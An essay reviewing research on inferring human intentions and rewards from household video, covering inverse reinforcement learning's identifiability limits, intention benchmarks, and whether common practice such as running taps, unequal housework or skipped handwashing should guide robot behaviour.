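Imagine a woman who comes into the kitchen, equally likely to want tea or to want to wash up, and reaches for the kettle. If people who want tea do this 80% of the time and people who want to wash up do it 10% of the time, the probability that she wants tea rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. But now suppose that she fills the kettle every morning from habit, whatever she wants. Both figures are then 80%, and the probability stays at 0.5. The inference depends on an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and a strong habit breaks it. (Behaviour alone can't determine a reward in general, for related reasons.)

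People's intentions are often clearer when something goes wrong. Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1995 that 18-month-old children who watched an adult try and fail to pull a toy dumbbell apart would then pull it apart themselves, although they had never seen anyone succeed. The adult's attempt ended with the dumbbell intact, so VIP's rule of treating the last frame as the goal would have gotten the intention wrong. Kitchen footage has many similar clues, such as a cook tasting the soup and adding salt, or somebody walking back across the room to straighten a towel. A retry is good evidence that the person wanted the result, since few people bother to correct something they don't care about. Elapsed-time labels treat the retry as steady progress, so they discard this evidence.

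Researchers have also tried to detect unintentional action directly. For the dataset *Oops!* (2020), Dave Epstein, Boyuan Chen and Carl Vondrick collected more than 20,000 videos from online compilations of mishaps, and annotators marked the moment when each action stopped going to plan. Neural networks learned to find that moment much better than chance, though less reliably than people. But most of the videos show obvious accidents such as falls, whereas someone who puts sugar in a guest's tea out of habit completes the action smoothly.

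The most direct recent test is *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made from Ego4D. It divides 32 videos into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds and cuts each one off just before its result becomes visible. Models had to describe what the person was trying to do, why that step mattered to the larger task, and what would come next. A language model scored each answer out of 100 for how well it matched an annotator's description. The best of 15 models, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, scored 55.1. On a smaller set of 320 steps, people averaged 70.7 and the same model scored 53.8. The comparison included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

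How the models reached their answers is more worrying than their scores. Pan and colleagues gave four of them only the last frame before the cut, and three did better with that single image than with the whole clip in order. Adding 15 seconds of earlier footage lowered all four scores, though one drop was small enough to be chance. Every version had the same number of frames, so the extra footage left fewer for the step itself. Corrections and retries are visible only over time, so a model that relies on the final image will miss them. Showing the models the result of the step raised their scores for the immediate goal by nearly eight points. That could be because people generally do what they mean to, or because annotators tended to describe whatever happened as the aim.

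The annotators may well have done so, since they were not the people in the videos and had to find the result of each step to decide where to cut it. A score of 70.7 therefore measures how much strangers agree with each other about what someone was trying to do. They agreed most about the immediate goal and least about what would come next, which they judged unpredictable in 29% of cases.

The scripted recordings of Veerabadran and colleagues don't have this weakness, because the goals were set before filming. Given four possible goals, people chose the right one 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to name the goal without options, they produced a relevant one 55% of the time. The goals were tasks for a digital assistant, such as setting a reminder, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

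*In the Eye of MLLM* (2025) found that models often misread the camera wearer's intentions from first-person video alone, and introduced a benchmark that adds a record of where the wearer was looking. Gaze is good evidence of which object somebody is about to use, but it is less clear that gaze can separate intention from habit. In 1999, Michael Land and colleagues recorded people's eyes as they made tea and found that the eyes followed nearly every step, even though tea-making takes very little conscious thought.

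The remaining option is to ask people, as Anscombe's definition would suggest. EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers named their actions while watching their own recordings, and HD-EPIC volunteers sometimes explained why they had done things. But Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often give plausible reasons for behaviour that had other causes, and someone watching herself rinse a jar will probably think of a reason for it. A developer building a reward could instead show people a sample of clips and ask whether they would want a robot to do the task the same way. Someone who leaves the tap running can answer that without knowing why she does it.

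## Could more footage settle what people want?

More footage can sometimes help a developer tell a wish from a habit. If a woman salts her dinner every evening, a longer record may include an evening when the salt cellar is empty, and what she does then can help show which it is. But no amount of footage removes the underlying difficulty that an observer has to work out two things at once: what the woman wants, and how well her behaviour serves it.

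### Many rewards make the same behaviour best

Suppose for now that she is perfectly rational. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows that a large set of rewards can still make the same behaviour optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because salting the food then earns as much as any other action. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. That excludes zero, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researchers, not the woman.

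Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nobody's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a more troublesome kind, in which two rewards differ by payments that cancel out:

r′ = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ can assign any number to a situation. Suppose a woman is making tea, there is no discounting, and Φ is 10 when the kettle is full and 0 when it is empty. The altered reward r′ adds 10 points when she fills the kettle and subtracts 10 when she pours the water out. These changes cancel by the time the tea is made, so both rewards predict the same footage.

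Footage from a different kitchen can help show whether a woman's reward comes from having tea or from turning the tap. If the tap ran dry, a reward that gave 10 points for each turn would keep her there all day, whereas a woman who just wanted tea would give up. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour in suitably different environments, or under different discount factors, can determine the reward up to an added constant.

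Their result assumes a particular formula for how people choose:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

In the model researchers call noisy rationality, a parameter β sets how reliably a person chooses the best action. When β is large she nearly always chooses it, and when β is 0 she chooses at random. Without an assumption of this kind, inferring what she wants from what she does becomes much harder.

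### Three explanations for salting every meal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer about a person's preferences without knowing how people choose. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, which is at least as much as any amount of footage could show.

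They start from the premise that behaviour comes from a reward and a planner together. The planner p is whatever process, rational or not, turns a reward R into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π and wants to find the reward R. But for any R, some planner produces π, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward is.

The table gives three pairs that fit a woman who salts every meal.

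| Explanation | Planner | Reward for a salted meal | Reward for an unsalted meal | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes salt | Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Pass the salt |
| She dislikes salt | Perverse: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Hide the salt |
| She doesn't mind | Habit: does what she did last time | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three predict with certainty that she will salt the next meal, so an observer who started by giving each a probability of one-third would still give each one-third after watching ten thousand dinners.

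Other observations can separate some of the pairs:

| Observation | Likes salt, rational | Dislikes salt, perverse | Doesn't mind, habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salt is in a cupboard | Fetches it | Fetches it | Eats without it |
| The soup is already salted, and she knows it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Salts it |
| She touches a hot pan, and she dislikes burns | Pulls her hand away | Keeps it there | Pulls her hand away |

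The first two situations can turn up in ordinary footage, so more footage can distinguish a liking from a simple habit. But it can't rule out every habit. If she fetches the salt from the cupboard, an observer can still propose a more elaborate habit that includes fetching it.

The perverse explanation is even harder to rule out. Picking the lowest value of −R is the same as picking the highest value of R, so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves every prediction unchanged in every situation. (In the cupboard example, the perverse woman's reward for effort has to be reversed too.) The hot pan rules out the perverse explanation only under the table's assumption that she dislikes burns. If she enjoyed them and was perverse, she would also pull her hand away. Everyone would accept the assumption, but it comes from knowledge of people, not from the video.

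### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations, such as the perverse diner, by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Any pair of planner and reward that fits a woman's behaviour also generates it, since one can run the planner on the reward. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The absurd pairs need only that program and a few extra lines, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "give one point for whatever she does", so they are always close to the minimum length. Even if her real wishes and failings were the shortest description of what she does, adding those lines to it would produce an absurd pair almost as short.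 The reverse of her real wishes, paired with a reversed planner, would also be about as short as the true pair.

This assumes a programming language in which the extra steps are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. A true account would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people and cultures disagree about that. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument doesn't need it, because if someone's wishes and their exact opposite are equally simple, simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

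They conclude that assumptions about what counts as a mistake must come from somewhere other than the behaviour. People evidently have such assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. Reward models for video are also built on such assumptions. VIP's last-frame rule treats everybody on film as having got what they wanted, and elapsed-time labels treat every second as useful. The theorem shows that collecting more video of the same kind can't check these assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

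One could argue that people have no fixed reward to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values shift with the order of the questions. If so, more footage is even less likely to settle what people want, because a longer recording can't uncover a preference that the person hasn't formed.

### Can a program learn how people go wrong?

An engineer may reply that very weak assumptions are enough. Assuming that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the perverse diner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method, in which Google learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. The model weighed traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

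That is a success, and it suggests that the theorem's worst cases need not affect everyday products. However, Google judged quality by how well the suggestions matched the routes people took. If a driver took a slow road to work every day from habit, a model would score better for recommending that road.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner along with the reward. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small mazes with good and bad squares. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network learned to imitate their planning, and a second step worked out which squares they wanted. The table shows how much of the possible reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over all 12 kinds of people.

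| How the program modelled people | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that they were perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed that they were noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from scratch | 2.6% |

So a program can learn something about people's biases if it starts with some known wishes or assumes that people are nearly rational. The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. The program that started from scratch was the best at predicting behaviour, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. In new mazes it predicted 72% of the perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the next best method. A developer who checked only how well each model predicted new footage would have chosen this program.

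The other results are encouraging, but the conditions were quite different from those in a kitchen. Shah and colleagues assumed that each person errs in the same way in every maze, whereas a cook may be careful with knives and careless with taps. The method that learned from known rewards used 7,000 demonstrations with the reward supplied to interpret 1,000 without it. Household video has nothing like that proportion. The scripted recordings of Veerabadran and colleagues, where the researchers chose the goals before filming, come closest. The neural network also planned imperfectly. For perfectly rational people, an exact planning program recovered 98.1% of the reward, about ten percentage points more than the learned planners.

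### When mistakes help and when they mislead

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour does. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever his preferences were, so his behaviour provided almost none of the information needed to identify them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to him, and his behaviour provided about half of that information.

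Similarly, a supermarket shopper who has planned the week's meals buys what the recipes need, while an impulsive shopper's purchases show how much he likes foods such as biscuits.

But the observer has to know that the driver is short-sighted. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisily rational, the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person took a small reward nearby because they didn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more. In many cases, the observer did much better by assuming the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. The researchers deliberately used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the observer's conclusions.

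Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2024 that even a mild error in the assumed planner, such as a slightly wrong discount factor, can produce a large error in the inferred reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), which included a study with real people, is somewhat more encouraging. Overestimating their rationality made the inferred reward much worse, but fitting β to data about them improved it, even when they had systematic biases that the formula leaves out.

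A wrong model will often fit the data well, which makes the error hard to detect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the noisily rational model can fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening, so it always yields a reward, which may not be the person's. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) has a counterexample, a simulated driver with limited attention. The researchers couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour by adjusting rewards, noise and patience, probably because they allowed only certain kinds of added reward. A large neural network trained on video is much less restricted, so a good fit is weak evidence that its designers understood the people on film.

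Researchers disagree about what the noise in the formula means. Chan and colleagues treat it as a form of irrationality. According to Rawat and Rust, economists use the same equation for people who always choose the best option but have reasons an outsider can't see. When a cook picks up the smaller pan, the formula can describe either a lapse or a good reason that the camera missed.

### People who are still learning

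Someone in a new kitchen makes mistakes that she will soon stop making. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from someone like her. They first assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then learn which action she prefers in each situation, but has no general guarantee of learning how much she prefers it or how she ranks the alternatives.

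Their proof uses a person who always does the same thing, much like the woman with the salt. This behaviour is equally good under a reward that favours that action and one that treats all actions alike. Any guess the observer makes will be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and a longer record doesn't shrink the error.

More is possible if her choices gradually come to follow the noisily rational formula, because the frequency of each action then reveals how much she values it. For two actions chosen with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference in reward is:

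(1/β) × ln(p₁/p₂)

If she salts nine meals out of ten, the difference is ln 9 divided by β, which is about 2.2 when β is 1 and only 0.22 when β is 10. She could have a strong liking that she acts on erratically or a faint one that she acts on consistently, and the observer has to know β to tell which. If she salts every meal, the formula gives no finite answer, and the guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove applies only once she has tried every action at least once. So the most regular behaviour, which is the easiest for a reward model to learn, is the least informative about how much people care.

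### Being filmed is not teaching

Household footage also leaves out information that an observer would need even with a good model of the planner. *Data for IRL*, a summary of research from a Swiss summer programme, gives the example of someone who walks the long way round because he doesn't know about a shortcut. A program that assumes he knows may conclude that he enjoys something along the longer route. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the related point that behaviour only partly reveals what an agent believes about the world. A man who whisks eggs by hand may love doing it, or he may not know there is an electric whisk in the cupboard.

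Short clips can hide the purpose of an action. In one example in *Data for IRL*, a partial route is consistent with a reward in any of six places. Missing details can also mislead a program. If an agent has to fetch a key before opening a chest, and the data doesn't record who has the key, the program may infer that walking to the key's corner is rewarding in itself. A clip of someone opening a drawer, closing it and opening another has the same problem if the camera never shows what the person was looking for.

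The people filmed also have no reason to make what they want clear. Mark Ho and colleagues found that people play a game differently when they are demonstrating it, and they explain the difference with two models of choice. Someone doing a task favours actions that bring a high reward, while someone showing it favours actions that would lead a watcher to infer the right reward, even if they take longer. To teach a robot that she likes salt, a woman might taste her soup, frown, add some, taste it again and nod, whereas at an ordinary lunch she might add it while looking at her phone.

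A program that treats candid footage as a lesson will infer advice that nobody intended. For example, a cook who doesn't check the oven may have forgotten, but the program would conclude that the oven doesn't need checking. If the program instead treats a lesson as ordinary behaviour, it may teach a robot to copy gestures meant only for the viewer, such as frowning at soup. Instructional videos on YouTube are closer to lessons than to ordinary behaviour, but the person in them is teaching viewers who already know to avoid starting a kitchen fire.

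### What questions and corrections add

The alternative to gathering evidence by watching people is to have them state a goal, correct a robot, choose between two results, or answer a question.

Suppose that after watching thousands of dinners, a robot still gives equal odds to a liking for salt and a mere habit. It now serves two bowls of soup, one salted, without saying which is which. Someone who likes salt picks the salted bowl 90% of the time, and someone who doesn't mind picks it half the time. If she picks it three times in a row, the probability that she likes salt becomes:

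0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) ≈ 0.85

Three bowls have done what the dinners couldn't, because the two explanations predict different choices.

Comparisons also work for tasks that people can't demonstrate. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. This took about 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time. The answers were real preferences between results, unlike the automatic comparisons Robometer learns from. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* reports that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people perform a task very badly. This makes sense for housework, since many people who can't fold a fitted sheet can tell when someone else has done it well.

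Corrections have the advantage that people make them without being asked. In the same year, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues had people push on a robot arm while it carried a cup. The robot treated each push as evidence about what the person wanted for the rest of the movement, so someone who pushed the arm down towards the table didn't have to keep pushing. Because a correction responds to something the robot has just done, much of the doubt about what the person is reacting to is removed. But a correction doesn't prove a considered preference, since someone may straighten a towel the robot hung up purely out of habit.

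Stated goals are useful even when they cover only a few tasks. If participants said before filming what they were about to do, a developer could compare their aims with what happened and learn how people typically go wrong. The stated aims would supply the known rewards that Shah and colleagues needed.

Speaking is behaviour too, so the theorem also applies to what people say. The perverse diner who hates salt would say that she loves it, and no series of questions would expose her. An observer who relies on answers must therefore still assume that people mostly mean what they say about simple matters. This is a more modest assumption than that people want everything they do, and it fails for different reasons. Politeness and the wording of a question distort answers, while habit and haste distort actions, so an answer that agrees with what someone does is better evidence than either alone.

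The main drawback of having a robot ask people what they want is that too many questions would try their patience. Footage can help decide which questions are worth asking. The robot can put milk in the fridge without checking if nearly every household on film keeps it there, but it should ask whether to rinse the suds off the plates if households differ.

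## Is common practice a good guide to how a machine should act?

Even with correctly labeled footage of every kind of household in the right proportions, and a way to tell which acts were only habits, a developer would still have to assume that a robot should do what people do. She would know a great deal about how people act in their kitchens, but she could not turn that into a reward without this assumption.

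### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality describe how things are for a while and then, without warning, start describing how things ought to be. He thought this step needed a justification, because an "ought" adds something that the earlier statements don't contain. For household video, the reasoning would go like this:

1. People usually do X when they do this task.
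2. A machine ought to do what people usually do.
3. So a machine ought to do X, and doing X should earn it a higher reward.

Footage can show what people commonly do, but not that a machine should do the same, which is the premise Hume would have asked about. Designers rarely state this premise, but they adopt it when they choose a rule such as "later frames are better", which rewards whatever people did next.

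An "ought" is easier to justify when the goal comes from the person acting. If a man wants a drawer open, and pulling the handle opens it, he ought to pull the handle. The footage only has to show that this works. The missing premise matters when the footage is also used to choose the goal, or to choose one method when another would be better for somebody else.

Common practice is doubtful in at least three areas of household life:

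- **Unequal housework.** In India's 2019 time-use survey, women who did unpaid domestic work spent 299 minutes a day on it, while men who did any spent 97. A robot trained on video from such homes might learn that a pan too big for the dishwasher goes to the woman at the sink.
- **Wasted water.** Many people leave the tap running while they scrub.
- **Skipped safety steps.** In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture reported on a study that filmed people cooking in test kitchens. They failed to wash their hands properly 97% of the time. An elapsed-time label would count going straight from raw chicken to the salad as progress.

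### Choices, preferences and welfare

Economists' idea of revealed preference offers one way to fill the gap. If people choose what they prefer, and are better off when they get it, then a machine that does as people do will serve them well. (This sets aside the problem that behaviour alone can't show what someone wants.)

In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) objected to using a single ranking of options to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her, and what she thinks should be done. Sen wrote that anyone who saw no difference between these "must be a bit of a fool".

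Sen's main example of the difference is commitment, which he distinguished from sympathy. If hearing about torture makes you ill, you have a personal reason to want it stopped, and that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so their choices are a poor guide to their welfare.

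Good manners can have the same effect. In one of Sen's later examples, a dinner guest would like an apple but doesn't take one because there is only one left. If there had been two, she would have taken one. A robot that learns its reward from many such dinners might wrongly infer that guests don't want the last apple.

A woman who washes up every night may like a clean kitchen, but she may also feel that she owes it to her family, or want to avoid an argument. She may have stopped wanting anything else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to the options they have. A robot that left the pans for her because she always does them would be relying on a preference that her circumstances had produced.

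Common practice is also a poor guide to water use and safety, but for different reasons. Someone who leaves the tap running may prefer to, but in a drought his neighbours then have less water. Someone who doesn't wash her hands after touching raw chicken probably hasn't thought about the risk, and she doesn't want food poisoning.

An economist could define preferences to include duty, manners and everything else that moves people to act. People would then choose what they prefer by definition, but getting it would not necessarily make them better off. Revealed preference works best for choices where the person has real alternatives, bears the consequences and soon finds out whether she likes the result, such as how strong to make her own tea.

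### Knowledge that nobody can state

Tradition provides a stronger argument for following common practice. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. They scrape and grate it, wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. Boiling the root would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but enough poison would remain to harm people who ate it over many years. A cook who tried skipping steps would therefore wrongly conclude that most of them were pointless.

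This is a good reason not to let a robot skip a step just because nobody can explain it. A discounted reward encourages this, because a robot that skips the two-day wait matches the picture of baked bread sooner. In this case, copying people would be much safer than optimising for the finished result.

The argument holds only if a practice has lasted long enough for people to improve it, and if mistakes harm the people who make them or their families. The running tap doesn't meet these conditions, because piped water is fairly recent in most homes and wasting it rarely harms the person responsible. Tradition might even favour the basin, which people used when they had to carry their water. Tradition is also a reason to keep safety steps, even if most people on film skip them. Unequal housework has lasted too, but that may be because it suits the people with the power to change it.

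Even where the argument works, it doesn't support doing what most people do. Most cooks in a worldwide collection of video have never prepared bitter cassava, so a model trained on all of them could easily miss the steps that make it safe to eat. A developer who took tradition seriously would learn those steps from the Tukanoan women who prepare it.

### Respect for local custom

Another argument for following common practice is that it shows respect. Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, says that "we shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems" because cultures have their own, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Learns Cultural Values by Watching Humans Play Video Games*. A visitor to a home where people take off their shoes does so too, without asking for proof that the custom is better. A robot that works there for years has even more reason to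 fit in, so if the family washes dishes in a basin, the robot should too.

However, we owe respect to people, and the people who share a custom may not all benefit from it. A robot that leaves the pans for the wife follows the household's custom, but it may respect her husband's wishes more than hers. On the other hand, she may think the arrangement is fair, and a robotics company has no obvious right to change it, so the respectful thing would be to ask her.

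Custom is a still weaker defence of wasting water, because people outside the home share the supply. It is weakest as a defence of skipping safety steps, since few hosts would be offended if a guest washed his hands before touching the food. And a reward pooled from thousands of homes doesn't follow any particular family's custom, so respect for custom is a reason to learn from the household where the machine works.

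### What people do and what they approve of

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues distinguish descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve of. The two can conflict, since most people in a town might leave the tap running even though most think it wasteful.

In a 2007 experiment, Wesley Schultz, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told households in a Californian town how their electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, but households below the average started to use more. When the researchers added a smiling face to the message to show approval, the low users mostly kept their use low. Like the message without the face, a reward based on average behaviour would push a frugal robot towards the average.

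Footage mainly records what people commonly do (descriptive norms), but people often treat common behavior as what one should do (injunctive norms). *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a study in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a certain kind of music was common in a group. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving reasons such as "that's not allowed".

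People also mix the two kinds of norm when they use the word "normal". In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches per day. One group guessed the average, a second gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the mean answer for "normal" was between the average and the ideal. The table gives three results.

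| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Times a month people clean their home | 5.57 | 6.75 | 4.72 |

Cleaning is an exception, because people's idea of a normal amount was lower than both the average and the ideal. So the pattern may not hold for every household chore.

In another experiment, 302 people saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well the tool worked. Some then adjusted a picture to show a tool of normal length, and others to show one of average length. The "normal" tool was closer to the length with the best grades, but the "average" one was not, which suggests that the participants hadn't simply misremembered the average.

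A householder who asks for a robot that behaves "normally" may therefore want something better than the average behavior in the videos. But normal doesn't mean good, since survey respondents considered it normal for 16% of students to cheat. *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence* advises doctors to think carefully before using the word "normal" with patients, partly because it blurs facts with judgments.

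Language models may also blur the average and the ideal, which would matter when rewards come from asking a model to judge a video. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal of 36 quantities, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 cases, that number was on the ideal side of the average. This is weak evidence, because most of the first numbers were between 2 and 4 whatever the topic, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. For many topics the ideal was 0 and the average was well above 4, so almost any small number would have counted as leaning towards the ideal. A test with an invented hobby is more convincing. They gave the model a list of hours people spent on the hobby, with a grade for each, and its first answers shifted towards the hours with better grades.

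### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could learn a group's values by observing its members. They recruited 300 American adults online, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a version of the video game *Overcooked*. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic.

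In the game, two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each scores 10 points for every onion soup they deliver within 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions near the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time away from making soup. In the first round, participants played on the left, and a computer-controlled chef on the right called for help.

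Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. The gap was statistically significant but less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many White participants shared more than many Latino participants did. The gap between men and women was twice as large, with men sharing more. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, but Oliveira and colleagues report that the cultural difference remained after they controlled for gender, age and politics.

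They then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for each group. The data were 2,958 recordings of a participant carrying an onion, 476 of which ended at the bridge. Eighteen numbers described each moment of the game, such as the chef's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward, and training adjusted it until an agent pursuing that reward moved much as the participants had. For comparison, the researchers also trained one reward only on recordings that ended in sharing and another only on recordings that didn't. They measured the altruism in each reward with a sharing ratio:

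average reward per step while sharing an onion / average reward per step while cooking it

The ratio was higher for the Latino group's reward than for the White group's, and both ratios were between those for the two comparison rewards. The Latino group's reward also had the higher ratio in six kitchens with different layouts, without further training.

In the more ambitious test, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit of money to a poorer agent at each of 100 steps. Both had to pay expenses of one or two units per step, but the first agent received a much larger salary. The researchers reused two numbers from the cooking game, applying the one for "the other chef has an onion" to "the other agent has money" and the one for "there are onions in my pot" to "I have money". They added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

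| Source of the reward | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when the agent itself has money |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings without sharing | 0 | 1 |
| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Recordings with sharing | 1 | 1 |

The agent with the Latino group's reward donated more often than the agent with the White group's. This was almost certain once the researchers had transferred the numbers by hand, because an agent that gets a reward of 0.27 when the other has money has more reason to give than one that gets 0.08. No people played the donation game, so the test doesn't show that people who share onions also share money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having them play it, and say that if their choices didn't match the agent's, the agent would be culturally misaligned.

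The learned rewards also don't directly measure generosity. Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as many onions per soup as White participants, but the reward learned for the other chef having an onion was about 3.4 times as large for Latino participants.

Another result raises doubts about whether the reward captures a lasting value. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, and the computer-controlled chef gave onions to half of them. When they returned to the easier side in the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The researchers learned the rewards from first-round data. Third-round data would presumably have produced a more generous reward from many of the same people, and their behaviour doesn't show which round better reflects what they value.

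The study shows that inverse reinforcement learning can pick up a difference in average behaviour between groups and reproduce it in new layouts. But it didn't examine what participants believed or intended, and they lost only points by sharing, because their pay was fixed. The data were also much cleaner than household video. The game recorded every move exactly, and the researchers had already chosen features relevant to sharing. A reward model for a real kitchen would have to work out from the images who needed help and what the helper would give up by providing it.

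Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could learn prejudice in the same way if it were common in the group, and suggest filtering out discriminatory or illegal behaviour. That is sensible, but to decide what to remove, the filter's designer needs a standard beyond what the group usually does.

### Taking the standard from somewhere else

One alternative is to base the reward on people's considered judgments. Before asking people how they want a robot to do a chore, a developer could tell them how much time and water each method takes and let them think it over. Similarly, Sen wanted to replace the single ranking with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings, so that a person can prefer to be someone who wastes less water.

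Learning from people's careful judgments would probably solve the problems of the running tap and the unwashed hands, because many people who do these things don't approve of them. But careful judgments are slow to collect, and people may endorse standards they would find maddening to live with. A majority can also be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy they suggest is to choose annotators from the people most affected, which for the pans would mean asking the women who now wash them.

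Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected would negotiate. People already judge a hired cook this way, expecting her to wash her hands even if they rarely wash their own. On this view, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, and won't harm others on their behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one aim against another, such as buying groceries.

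Role norms can protect people who don't own the robot, including the wife at the sink and the neighbours in a drought. But somebody has to organise the negotiation, and the parties may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that separate systems can follow different standards where they hardly affect anyone else, which seems right for most questions about folding towels. They also suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, which is riskier because a company could easily imagine everyone agreeing to what suits it.

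The simplest alternative is to follow the user's instructions. If the user says "Wash these in the basin," the robot knows where to wash them, which it could not learn from thousands of clips. But instructions leave out much that people take for granted, such as that the robot shouldn't flood the floor. The person giving them also may not speak for the household. If a husband tells the robot to leave the pans for his wife, obeying him has the same result as copying the footage. Instructions therefore work best within limits set by the robot's role.

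Under any of these alternatives, footage could still supply know-how, such as how to hold a wet plate and what a clean one looks like. It is hard to separate this from people's habits, however. In the earlier washing-up example, a model trained mostly on people using taps gave the tap robot a discounted total of 0.78 and the basin robot 0.75, although both did the job equally well. Suppose the tap uses 60 litres and the basin 10, and the developer subtracts a charge c for each litre:

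total = score from footage − c × litres used

With the water penalty c set at 0.001, the tap's total reward falls to 0.72 and the basin's to 0.74, so the robot has a reason to use the basin. Any penalty above 0.0006 would have the same effect. The developer can't learn the right penalty from video of people washing up, because it depends on how much the water matters to everyone who shares it. Washing hands after touching raw chicken should be a fixed requirement instead, because a robot that was only penalized for skipping it would skip it whenever the reward for finishing sooner outweighed the penalty.
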